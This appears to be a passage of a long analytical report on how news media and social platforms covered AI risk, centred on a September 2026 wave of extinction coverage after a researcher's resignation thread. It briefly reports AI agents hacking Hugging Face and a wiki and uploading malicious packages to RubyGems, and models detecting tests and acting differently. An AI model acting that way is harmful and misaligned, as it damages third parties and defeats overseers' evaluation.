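The best measurement of how strongly negativity attracts readers comes from Upworthy, a website that grew very fast in the early 2010s by testing its headlines. It showed visitors different headlines for the same story at random and counted the clicks. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 of these trials, which ran between January 2013 and April 2015. Their 53,699 headlines were seen more than 205 million times and clicked about 2.8 million times.

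For a headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3 per cent, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0 per cent. These changes are relative to an average click rate of 1.39 per cent, so one more negative word would raise the rate to about 1.42 per cent, or 32 extra clicks for every 100,000 showings. The gain is tiny for one story but adds up for a site that publishes thousands, and the effect was strongest for stories about government and the economy.

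Other features of a headline matter more. For a story about a little girl's answers to questions about five cartoons, a headline with the word "crushed" drew clicks from 1.10 per cent of viewers, while one with the word "troubling" drew 0.66 per cent. Each headline contained one negative word by the researchers' dictionary. Upworthy also randomised whole headlines, not single words, so negative headlines may have differed from the others in ways that the researchers' controls for length and complexity did not capture.

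Robertson and colleagues predicted, before seeing the main data, that fear and anger words would bring more clicks. Anger words had no clear effect. Headlines with more fear words got slightly fewer clicks, about 0.7 per cent fewer for each standard deviation, while sadness words raised clicks by about as much. An extinction headline would probably contain both negative words and fear words, so the trials don't predict whether its wording would raise or lower clicks.

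Robertson and colleagues suggest that fear and anger may matter more when people share a story than when they click on one, because only sharing is public. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* points out that if readers share bad news more often, journalists have an incentive to produce more of it.

The trials also come from a single clickbait site, whose headlines lost much of their power as readers got used to them. They compare different wordings of the same story, not different stories, so they can help an editor word the headline on a story about AI's benefits but can't show that a story about extinction would attract more readers. That part of the argument relies on research about what editors select and on what newspapers have printed.

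### Which risks the news covers

Editors do not seem to choose stories about AI risks by drama alone, since extinction did not dominate the coverage in the largest study so far. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) collected English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024 through GDELT, a database of online news from around the world. It used GPT-4o to summarise every negative effect of AI that an article mentioned and sort the summaries into categories. The final set contained 16,312 articles from 157 outlets in 27 countries.

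| Kind of risk | Examples | Share of articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Lost jobs, election manipulation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy, discrimination, copyright | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance, loss of creativity | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Abusive or violent material | 8.3% |
| Existential | Extinction, loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | Energy and water use | 1.9% |

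An article could count in several rows, so the shares add up to more than 100 per cent. Economic risks appeared in about a quarter of the articles. Discrimination, the subject of the benefits story, appeared in 13 per cent, nearly twice the share for existential risk.

When the researchers compared GPT-4o's labels with their own on 1,060 examples, it scored 0.60 out of 1 on a measure that combines how many relevant items it found with how many of its choices were right. They therefore kept only the six categories in which it had found at least 70 per cent of the relevant items. As a rough upper limit, if GPT-4o missed 30 per cent of the articles about existential risk and never labelled one by mistake, their true share would be a little over 10 per cent (7.2 ÷ 0.7), still far behind societal and legal risks.

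The counts don't measure prominence, so an article that mentions extinction in its last paragraph counts as much as a front-page story entirely about it. The researchers could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they had selected, often because of paywalls, so subscription newspapers are probably underrepresented.

Existential risk made up 9.1 per cent of the coverage in right-leaning outlets and 6.8 per cent in left-leaning ones, while environmental risk made up 0.7 and 2.4 per cent respectively. Europe and the Middle East had the highest shares of coverage of existential risk, at 9.0 per cent, and Africa had the lowest.

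### Differences between countries and between left and right

The same three researchers then compared six countries, using a different list of risks and a smaller set of 12,385 articles from the same period. GPT-4o did much better this time, scoring 0.90 on 300 examples. The two studies don't independently confirm each other, because they drew on the same database and used similar search terms. The next table shows the share of each country's articles that covered each of three risks, out of the seven kinds in the six-country study.

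| | Socioeconomic and environmental | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxic content |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% |
| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% |

Allaham and colleagues suggest that the legacy of apartheid and the conflicts in the Middle East may explain why South African and Israeli outlets wrote most about discrimination and toxic content. That is plausible, but the study did not test it.

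The researchers also sorted 7,893 US articles from 69 outlets by political leaning, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. Right-leaning outlets covered discrimination and toxic content more often than left-leaning ones, in 36.1 per cent of articles against 24.9 per cent. The difference came from the subjects of the articles. Right-leaning outlets reported that Google's Gemini had drawn the American founding fathers as people of colour and that chatbots were biased against conservatives. Left-leaning outlets reported on mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour and on a pregnant woman whom police had arrested because of a false facial-recognition match. A story about a biased benefits algorithm would fit more easily into the left-leaning outlets' coverage.

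Coverage of system failures also differed by political leaning. Left-leaning outlets wrote about chatbots with weak safeguards, while right-leaning ones wrote more about systems that might wipe out humanity. But the right-leaning group contained only about 460 articles, so a few prolific outlets could have shaped its figures.

The six-country paper summarises older British studies that suggest such divisions change quickly. In 2018 Brennen found that right-leaning British outlets stressed economics and geopolitics, including automation, national security and investment, while left-leaning ones stressed ethics, including discrimination, algorithmic bias and privacy. A few years later, Roe and Perkins examined headlines about ChatGPT and AI and found no evidence of strong polarisation. The findings may differ because headlines have little room for a political angle, or because every paper was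 briefly covering the same story about ChatGPT.

### Does existential risk crowd out the rest?

With a share of about 7 per cent, extinction is unlikely to have pushed other risks out of the news before late 2024, but a share from a single period can't show whether coverage of those risks changed. Suppose a newspaper runs 100 articles a month on AI risks, seven of them about extinction. In a month of alarm it runs 200, 107 of them about extinction. The share of articles on other risks falls from 93 to about 47 per cent, although their number hasn't changed. Other risks lose coverage only if the paper runs fewer than 93 articles on them to make room for extinction. It might equally run more, because editors who have just hired an AI reporter want more AI stories of every kind.

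Nobody seems to have published such a before-and-after count for September 2026. That month, in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) accused technology executives of drawing attention away from data centres and AI weapons. Hoes and Gilardi tested for distraction among audiences and found none, but neither their experiments nor the content analyses show what editors dropped that month.

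Much AI coverage isn't about risk. For *AI as We Describe It*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how people present language models in health contexts, using 21,773 news articles, research press releases, YouTube and TikTok videos and Reddit posts from December 2022 to December 2024. The tone was generally positive and became more so. Most items described single episodes, and when they mentioned a risk, it was usually that the information might be wrong. They rarely explained that these systems generate new text instead of looking up answers. TikTok and Reddit posts mentioned risk even less than news articles did. Coverage of AI in health is probably more favorable than coverage of other uses, since readers like stories about better diagnoses, so the finding may not hold for subjects such as war or work. Still, it shows that the typical reader of the past few years has seen a good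 deal of positive AI news alongside the warnings.

The evidence in this area is thin. Only about eight (3.2 per cent) of the 251 studies that Biały and colleagues reviewed analysed news media.

### Narratives and frames

Counting the risks mentioned in the news doesn't show how the news arranges its material into a story. According to a summary by Anthis and colleagues, Gilardi and colleagues examined the volume and sentiment of AI news and proposed four narratives. The first concerns existential risk, the second effective accelerationism (the view that people should develop AI as fast as possible), and the third immediate risks to society. The fourth weighs several kinds of risk against one another. The 7 per cent figure suggests that the news contained much more material for the immediate-risk narrative than for the existential one, though the two studies' categories don't match exactly.

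Anthis and colleagues used software to group millions of newspaper articles and Twitter posts from 2018 to 2024 by topic. They also interviewed 57 AI professionals about these topics, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023, before and after ChatGPT's release. They describe three debates, rather than a list of narratives, in which people compete to establish their own frame. The debate about method is over whether engineers design AI from the top down or AI emerges when they use far more computing power. The debate about mind is over whether an AI system is a tool or something like a person. The debate about morality is mainly over whether to slow AI development down or speed it up.

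The study was designed to develop a theory, so it doesn't measure how common each frame is, and its interviews show how professionals think, not how readers do. It is still useful for understanding news values. The debate about speed gives reporters two opposing camps and a pending decision, while the debate about method is hard to turn into a headline. Method is probably just as important for judging the danger, because it affects whether developers can predict what their systems will do.

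Newsrooms can also build conflict into the format. In September 2026 the news site Zeteo published a pair of essays on whether AI might kill everyone. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that the threat was real, and the next day the critic Paris Marx replied with *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*. Two strong arguments serve readers better than one, but this format leaves out people who think the risk is small yet worth spending money on.

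### Who is quoted

Companies are a convenient source for AI news because they announce products on a schedule, employ press officers and have the only access to their unreleased models. "An Industry-Led Debate", the 2018 British study, found that nearly 60 per cent of articles centred on industry products, announcements or initiatives. About a third of the sources came from industry, roughly twice the share from universities. Allaham and colleagues count journalists' independence from companies as a reason to trust news as a record of AI's harms. The 2018 figures suggest that journalists are less independent than this implies when the company is also their main source.

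Critics of the AI industry now worry less about coverage of product launches than about coverage of warnings. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* argues that reporters have let the industry set the terms of debate, and that boosters and doomers are alike because both proclaim the technology's awesome power. It quotes the linguist Emily Bender's complaint about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". Reporters treat people inside the companies as experts and outside critics as a separate group of sceptics.

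Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argues that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators, because most of their predictions have been wrong. This goes too far as a rule for reporters. Insiders are poor at predicting the distant future, but they know what their systems have done recently, and are sometimes the only people who know. It would be more sensible for reporters to treat an employee's account of a test differently from the same employee's forecast of human extinction.

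Which insiders speak also matters. In September the non-profit Palisade Research released video interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Several put the chance of human extinction at 10 per cent or more, and one put it at about half. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that the makers acknowledge the sample is not representative. They approached people they knew, those with something to say were more likely to agree, and safety teams are overrepresented. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers to be suspicious of her because the lab pays her. A news story that quotes three of the twelve has the same problems and usually doesn't mention them.

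### September 2026 as a test

On 8 September, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon posted a resignation thread that set off the largest wave of coverage of existential risk so far. Its claims were old, and Prospect mentions Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Stephen Hawking's warnings and a 2025 book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky before asking why this post had such an impact.

News values partly explain the coverage. An employee turning on his employer supplies conflict, and a resignation is easier to report than an argument in a book because it happens on a particular day. But a Fox News column, reposted as Formosa Deportiva's *Las advertencias de extinción de la IA dominan los titulares*, called Coxon someone nobody had heard of, so the wave did not start with someone famous. Famous people joined within days, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, Anthropic's chief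 Dario Amodei and President Trump. Timing probably helped too, because detailed reports on the Hugging Face break-in had appeared less than two weeks earlier.

The harshest critics called the coverage credulous. *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, by the technology writer Karl Bode, had already argued that the press's obsession with doomsday hides a deadlier problem, the collapse of public regulators. Ten days later, his *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* argued that doom stories let media companies chase clicks without challenging wealth and power. His argument about incentives is good, and it fits the difference in cost between covering the lab chief and covering the benefits algorithm. Bode is less careful about the claims he attacks. He says the press told the public that software had gained human-level awareness, and that Coxon feared software had become sentient.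 But the passages of the thread that other critics quote warn of self-improving superintelligence, which does not require awareness.

Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, writes that journalists repeated round numbers and seldom asked for evidence. The best-known example is from the BBC's *Newsnight* on 9 September. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic had put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Hinton told the presenter Victoria Derbyshire that this was "not unreasonable", and she answered, "Wow. Oh my god." Her reaction was understandable, but viewers did not learn where the number came from or what would change Hinton's mind.

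American television also seems to have muddled the number. Fox News' *BROADCAST BIAS* (2026) quotes David Muir opening ABC's evening news on 15 September by attributing the estimate of more than 10 per cent to "a former AI researcher". The estimate was Hubinger's, and he still worked at Anthropic. The former researcher was Coxon, whose thread said that people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". ABC appears to have combined Hubinger's number and Coxon's resignation into one warning that was more dramatic than either.

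The Fox column says the networks broadcast "forecasts, not facts", but its evidence partly contradicts this. It describes an NBC interview on 14 September in which Josh Tyrangiel of *The Atlantic* said people should be extremely worried because of the Hugging Face break-in, which was a real event. Fox was also criticising its competitors, and it had given Coxon airtime itself.

Other critics thought the coverage was useless more than gullible. Linehan (2026), in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, wrote in the *Irish Times* that it left readers "uncomfortably short on answers". The newsletter Big Technology, in *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation*, complained that only two opinions were getting through: that AI will probably kill us all, and that such warnings are marketing. It called the percentages given for the risk guesswork that looks like mathematics.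 It also rejected the marketing theory, because warnings invite pauses and hearings that could cost the companies money just before they sell shares to the public. This is a strong argument against the idea that companies planned the alarm, although a warning can hurt a company and still exaggerate its product.

Defenders of the coverage say it is a journalist's job to report what insiders believe. *The Wall Street Journal* went further, according to Kommersant's review of the world press, *«Огромные команды с гигантскими бюджетами работают над уничтожением человечества»*. It argued that when employees scream warnings despite the money at stake, that is itself evidence that the risks may be colossal. *Der Spiegel*'s commentator admitted that six months earlier he would probably have dismissed the warnings as publicity through fear, but the hacking by swarms of agents had changed his mind.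 The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* compares such incidents to cockroaches, because seeing one probably means there are more.

The *Journal* is right that belief can be evidence, but the strength of its argument depends on who becomes an insider. People who already fear AI often take jobs in AI safety, so some of them would be frightened at any company, dangerous or not. Insiders' warnings would be better evidence if they came from staff who had joined without such fears, or if they had grown stronger after a particular event. The change of mind in *Der Spiegel* is of the second kind, because the writer named what caused it.

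A newsroom that only wants to report beliefs could also have checked how common they are. Coxon had made a claim about what people building AI think, and a relevant survey came out the same month. Smartmania reports that the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers in December 2024 how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The 1,489 who answered gave a median of 10 per cent and an average of 18 per cent. The survey suggests that Hubinger's concern is shared beyond a few people at one company, but it doesn't confirm his number, because only about a tenth of those contacted replied and the question covered more than everybody dying.

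Some reporters went beyond beliefs about AI and covered what AI agents had done. As The Nation recounts, Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had also hacked a German wiki, and OpenAI had to acknowledge it. Outside researchers then reported that the agents had uploaded some 2,000 malicious packages to RubyGems, a code repository that programmers around the world rely on. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had been active on RubyGems but called their actions benign. The company did not decide how this story was framed, and readers could check both accounts against a list of the uploaded files.

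## How warnings spread online and through insiders

News values help explain which warnings editors choose, but a warning can reach a very large audience before most editors decide whether to cover it. Jacob Coxon's resignation thread had 86 million views the morning after he posted it, according to Harding in *Anthropic Researcher Claims AI Could ‘Kill Us All,’ Publicly Quits*. Two models from research on earlier scares describe how this can happen. The social amplification of risk describes how people and institutions strengthen or weaken a danger signal as they pass it on. The availability cascade explains why each of them comes to believe or repeat it.

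### The social amplification of risk

Roger Kasperson and colleagues introduced this framework in *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988) to explain why some hazards that experts rated as minor caused strong public concern and large economic losses. They compared information about a danger to a radio signal that passes through stations, each of which can strengthen it, weaken it or add noise. A station may be a scientist, a newspaper, a government agency, a campaign group or a neighbour.

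The process begins when an event or a report releases information about a danger. The people who receive it notice only part of it and interpret that part, often by comparing it with dangers they can easily recall. They decide what the danger means for things they value, check their view with friends or colleagues, and pass the signal on, ignore it or protest. These reactions have consequences, such as falling sales, lawsuits and new regulations. Other people treat these consequences as further signs of danger, and the concern spreads to other companies and technologies. Kasperson and colleagues thought a signal was more likely to grow if there was a lot of information, or if the information was disputed by experts, dramatic, or worded in a way that had strong symbolic associations.

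Despite its name, the framework also covers how danger signals weaken. Radon, a natural radioactive gas that collects in houses, causes thousands of lung cancer deaths in the United States every year. It rarely makes the news because nobody can see it, no company is to blame, and the victims die one at a time, decades after they breathed it.

Warnings from AI insiders have faded too. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares Coxon's thread with earlier warnings. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products", and his post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's warning that the world was in peril, made when he left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, drew about 1 million views in 48 hours. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking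 the US government to support tools for slowing AI development. None of these caused alarm like September's, although their content was similar and some of the people were more senior than Coxon.

Lichtenberg's main explanation is that the audience had changed. When Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about AI in 2023, hardly anyone objected to data centres, but by the spring of 2026 most Americans did. In Kasperson's terms, the later warning reached stations that were already receptive to bad news about AI.

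The radio comparison is weaker for existential risk because researchers can't say that society has amplified a risk without knowing how large the risk is. Health agencies can estimate deaths from radon, but experts' estimates of the risk of extinction from AI range from almost nothing to more than half. The framework can therefore show who strengthened Coxon's warning and who weakened it, but not whether the public ended up too frightened or not frightened enough.

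### Availability cascades

The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a related process in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999). In an availability cascade, a claim seems more plausible the more often people repeat it, and the process reinforces itself. It has informational and reputational components.

In an informational cascade, people learn from what others appear to believe. Suppose everyone who sees a warning has a private hunch about it that is right 70 per cent of the time, and can also see what earlier people said. If the first two people endorse the warning, a third person should endorse it too, even if her own hunch is that it is false, because two hunches outweigh one. The same applies to everyone after her, so a thousand endorsements contain no more information than the first two. If the warning is false, the first two people will both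 be wrong 9 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.3), and the crowd will follow them.

In the reputational part, people endorse a claim, or keep quiet about their doubts, to win others' approval. A politician who privately thinks a scare is exaggerated may still call for action if opposing it would look heartless. Each part strengthens the other, because when doubters stay silent, the belief looks unanimous and therefore more reliable.

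Kuran and Sunstein call people who deliberately try to start such a process availability entrepreneurs. One of their cases is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, next to an old chemical waste dump. The residents' campaign in the late 1970s led to an evacuation and helped bring about a national clean-up law. Kuran and Sunstein argue that the alarm went well beyond the evidence of harm to health.

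As Lichtenberg notes, a cascade can carry a true warning as easily as a false one, so Coxon's reach doesn't make him more credible than Sharma or Hinton. It doesn't make him less credible either. (*Fortune*'s journalists used generative AI as a research tool for Lichtenberg's article, according to a note at the end.)

### Why small differences in sharing matter

A simple formula shows how nearly identical posts can spread very differently. Suppose v people see each share of a post and a fraction p of them share it in turn. Each share then leads to an average of R = vp further shares. If R is below 1, each round of sharing is on average smaller than the one before, and the expected number of sharers, including the author, is 1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R).

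If each share reaches 200 viewers and 0.4 per cent of them pass the post on, each share leads to an average of 0.8 more (R = 0.8), and the post has five sharers on average. If 0.48 per cent pass it on, which is one extra share for every 1,250 viewers, R is 0.96 and the average rises to 25 sharers. If R is 1 or more, the average has no limit, and the post keeps spreading until it runs out of people who haven't seen it.

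The same 20 per cent rise in p has much less effect on a post that few people wanted to share anyway.

| R before | R after | Expected sharers before | Expected sharers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.24 | 1.25 | 1.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 5 | 25 |

These are averages, and luck plays a large part. Even when R is 0.96, there is a 38 per cent chance that none of the author's 200 viewers shares the post (0.9952²⁰⁰), so the same warning can fail one day and spread widely the next.

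The formula assumes that every share reaches the same number of people, but on real platforms a few large accounts reach far more than the rest. In *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion* (2016), Sharad Goel and colleagues examined about a billion cases of sharing on Twitter. They concluded that a post's popularity depended largely on the size of its largest broadcast, and much less on long chains of people passing it to friends.

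The formula also has no term for ranking algorithms, the software that decides which posts appear in a user's feed. These algorithms typically favour posts that get many reactions, so v grows when p does. Smitha Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's ranked feed contained more emotionally charged posts and more hostility towards political opponents than a chronological feed. Users did not prefer the political posts that the algorithm picked.

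Figures for two of the resignations suggest how much v can matter. Lichtenberg gives about 5,000 reposts and roughly 1 million views for Sharma, or one repost for every 200 views. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, counted 164,000 reposts and 169 million views for Coxon's opening post on 13 September, or one repost for every 1,030 views. Coxon's viewers were therefore only about a fifth as likely to repost as Sharma's. His post did better partly because it got five times as many views per repost, which points to large accounts and X's algorithm. The comparison is rough because the Sharma figures are rounded, many views don't come from reposts, and a post that spreads beyond its usual audience reaches more people who don't care enough to share it.

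### Emotional wording

The Upworthy trials measured clicks, so they can't show how wording affects sharing. In *What Makes Online Content Viral?* (2012), Jonah Berger and Katherine Milkman analysed nearly 7,000 *New York Times* articles and found that those provoking anger or anxiety were more likely to make the newspaper's most-emailed list, while sad ones were less likely to. They think this is because anger and anxiety make people want to act and sadness makes them passive.

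In *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks* (2017), William Brady and colleagues counted words in about 563,000 tweets on gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. Each additional word that was both moral and emotional, such as "greed", was associated with about 20 per cent more retweets. Words that were only emotional, such as "fear", were not consistently associated with more retweets.

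Jason Burton and colleagues tested the same model on other sets of tweets in *Reconsidering evidence of moral contagion in online social networks* (2021) and found that its results did not hold reliably. The moral-emotional model performed no better than a deliberately absurd one they built, which predicted retweets from the number of Xs, Ys and Zs in a tweet. With hundreds of thousands of tweets, almost any feature of the text will correlate with sharing somewhere. Brady and Jay Van Bavel replied with a replication registered in advance and a pooled analysis of the existing studies. Both again showed more sharing for moral-emotional words, though the increase was smaller than the original 20 per cent.

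The effect probably exists, but it is modest and varies between topics. The studies of real tweets also can't show that the words caused the sharing. Angry words may appear mostly in posts about shocking events, which people would have shared whatever the wording.

Brady's 20 per cent is an increase in total retweets, which already include the later rounds of sharing, so it also shouldn't be put into the spread formula as an increase in p. In the example with R = 0.8, a post has four sharers besides its author. A 20 per cent increase brings that to 4.8, which only requires p to rise from 0.4 to about 0.414 per cent. Going from five sharers to 25, counting the author, would need a much stronger effect than any of these studies found for a single word.

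In the first of their posts, Coxon accused two companies of acting irresponsibly and "gambling with our lives", which added a moral charge to the warning of danger. Sharma's warning that the world was in peril was at least as frightening, but Sharma didn't accuse anyone so directly. This difference fits Brady's result, but two posts that also differ in many other ways are weak evidence.

### The Coxon thread, day by day

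Coxon, a British mathematician then aged 27, had joined X only in January. He worked on pretraining, the stage at which a language model learns its basic abilities from huge amounts of text. He spent most of his three years in the industry at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic, in May 2026 according to most reports. The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* reports that he switched from training models to research on making them safer a week before he resigned, but a "feeling of impending doom" remained.

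Kleine Zeitung's *Jetzt kennt ihn jeder* has the fullest account of how Coxon prepared the thread, drawn partly from an interview he gave to CNN. He wrote it in advance, revised it several times with a friend and asked about ten people to share it. He wanted it to go "a bit viral" but said he had not expected an explosion.

On the evening of Tuesday, 8 September, Coxon posted seven messages from a park bench in San Francisco's Alamo Square. He wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* quotes him as saying that executives choose their words in the press "to sound sensible", but that he heard the same people "express fear privately". About ten minutes later, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts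 AI progress, shared the thread with his 50,000 followers.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), replied within hours: "Jacob is correct here, we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He added that Anthropic had no plan that was clearly on track. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) had reported his reply by 12:30 a.m. in San Francisco.

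**Wednesday, 9 September.** The thread passed 90 million views in its first 24 hours and drew comments from people in very different political camps. The Turkish report *Yapay zeka devi Anthropic çalışanı Coxon'un istifası, sosyal medyada geniş yankı uyandırdı* mentions the billionaire investor Bill Ackman, the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang, the writer Alex Berenson and the broadcaster Krystal Ball. Two more Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, supported the account, and Benton called it "broadly accurate". Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the danger at 70 per cent unless governments regulated the technology or the companies slowed down together.

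Coxon spoke to Axios the same day, according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*, and also gave interviews to *Wired* and CBS News. Television news covered the story that evening. PBS News Hour introduced its report with the thread's view count, then turned to a *Wall Street Journal* reporter for an explanation. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an "online panic" that began when millions of people discovered that leading AI researchers routinely calculate the odds of human extinction. The researchers had done this openly for years.

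**Thursday, 10 September.** The count passed 150 million. Forlini (2026), a reporter who covers AI for *Fortune*, complained that Coxon had not answered the most essential question, what people should do about it. This was a little unfair, because Coxon's sixth post had suggested that a solution might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". But he gave no advice that an ordinary reader could act on.

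On Saturday 12 September, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, published a 3,800-word essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he called on companies to slow the improvement of their models. The next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." OpenAI's Sam Altman, Microsoft's Satya Nadella, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk all supported the essay. By then the thread had 169 million views, close to the final figure of 171 million that Kleine Zeitung gives.

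As paddo points out, Amodei agreed with Coxon about the danger, but his essay explicitly rejected a halt to training or technical progress. Within five days, a researcher's demand for a possible ban had become a chief executive's proposal for a managed pace. The proposal called for outside evaluators with permanent access to the companies, agreement among the companies on safety standards, and cooperation between governments, including rival ones.

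Other company heads tried to play down the warning. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued that companies already had strong reasons to move safely, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia also opposed a broad slowdown. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports that a Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop". Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, wrote that asking Coxon about extinction was like asking an air-conditioning technician about climate change. He was questioning Coxon's expertise, but he was hardly complacent about AI, since OpenAI's agents had broken into his company's systems in July.

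Colleagues' replies may have mattered more than the thread itself. Anthropic had stayed quiet after Sharma's resignation, and paddo argues that Coxon's spread because people still inside the companies confirmed it. The timing fits this explanation, since Hubinger replied on the first night and most of the views came later. But the thread had probably started to spread before Hubinger saw it, and *The Wall Street Journal* was also working on the story, so nobody can say how many views his reply added.

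The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls the episode a preference cascade, in which people who had hidden a belief start to express it once others do. Kuran developed this idea before he wrote with Sunstein. From outside, a preference cascade looks like the reputational part of an availability cascade, because both produce a rush of similar statements. But in the reputational case, people say what they think others want to hear rather than what they believe.

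Many AI researchers had already given a substantial chance of catastrophe in their private answers to the AI Impacts survey, and more than 1,100 employees had signed the letter in July. Hubinger and his colleagues were therefore probably voicing views they already held. There is no such evidence for politicians who had never mentioned the subject before that week.

### What quitting adds to a warning

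An insider who gives something up to warn that AI is dangerous is more convincing than someone who gives up nothing. Economists call this costly signalling, and it works because an action reveals a person's beliefs only if someone without those beliefs would be less likely to take it.

Coxon's losses were partly financial. Anthropic's staff must stay for six months before they own any of their shares, and he left after four, so he got none. The Free Press Journal, drawing on an Axios interview with him, contrasts him with the Google researchers who resigned over safety after years in the job, when they already owned their shares. Without shares, he had nothing to gain from a rise in Anthropic's value, which weakens the suspicion that he was advertising the company.

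Coxon's sacrifice is hard to measure. He said that money had barely affected his decision, which makes giving it up a weaker signal. He also still owned shares in OpenAI, which he accused in the same warning. Those shares would probably lose value if his warning led to a slowdown, but they might gain value if strict rules kept new competitors out, so his financial interest is unclear.

Coxon could be sincere and still be wrong. Sincerity matters most for claims about an insider's own experience, and Coxon offered limited evidence of that kind. He told *TIME*, in an interview reprinted in The Bhutanese as *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, that no single breakthrough had made him leave. He had concluded that progress was speeding up and was not under control. He told Axios that he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of rivals. He did report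 that models now detect when someone is testing them and take this into account, but Anthropic had published similar observations itself.

Only one of his important claims, that senior people were more afraid than they admitted in public, depended on private knowledge. An insider is the best possible witness on that question. The claim could also be checked quickly, because the people he described could deny it. Several instead confirmed it under their own names while they still worked at the companies. The claim about beliefs inside the companies is therefore well supported, but whether those beliefs are correct remains an open question.

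Mowshowitz argues in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that AI companies can't be using warnings of doom as marketing, because their culture discourages employees from discussing the danger, especially at Anthropic. If the companies wanted the message out, he says, worried employees would not have to resign to deliver it. This argument is weaker because Hubinger, Marks and Benton all worked at Anthropic and spoke freely that week, even though staff may well be under pressure not to.

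### The charge that someone staged it

Within a day or so, critics on the political right called Coxon a plant whose job was to frighten lawmakers into restricting AI. The blogger Althouse (2026), in *I'm real and these are my real beliefs*, quotes the *Washington Post* as saying they did so "with little evidence". More evidence appeared on 24 September, when Pirate Wires, a technology and politics publication, reported that the public relations firm DEY. Ideas + Influence had worked with him.

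| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Coxon planned the thread and asked people to share it | He said so himself |
| A newspaper had the story in advance | Sceptics found a *Wall Street Journal* article that quoted him 18 minutes before he posted, according to paddo |
| A public relations firm arranged his interviews | Two unnamed sources, and an email in which the firm tried to book him for 9 September |
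| The firm had already booked another prominent campaigner for the same days | One unnamed source |
| Anthropic or its allies directed the whole episode | No public evidence |

The first two items are ordinary. People who resign with a public message often tell a journalist first, on condition that nothing is published before an agreed time. The firm's role is more awkward for Coxon. When Bret Baier of Fox News asked whether he had worked with third parties on his campaign, he answered "Not at all". Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* reports that the firm does not list him as a client and that neither he nor the firm immediately responded to Pirate Wires. An email from a firm offering an interview with someone doesn't prove that he hired it, but it is hard to reconcile with Coxon's answer.

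His statement to the *Washington Post* was narrower. The paper paraphrased him as saying that he hadn't worked with any organisations to promote the announcement before he posted it. Althouse immediately noticed how much this left open. An email about interviews on 9 September doesn't contradict the statement, since the thread was already out by then. The claim that the firm had booked Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in advance would contradict it if Coxon knew. But that detail came from a single source, as SmokingJoe (2026) shows in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*, a copy of Pirate Wires' own post. The evidence suggests that Coxon had more professional help with his interviews than he admitted. Smith (2026), in *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped*, goes further than the evidence supports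 by treating the report as proof that he misled the public.

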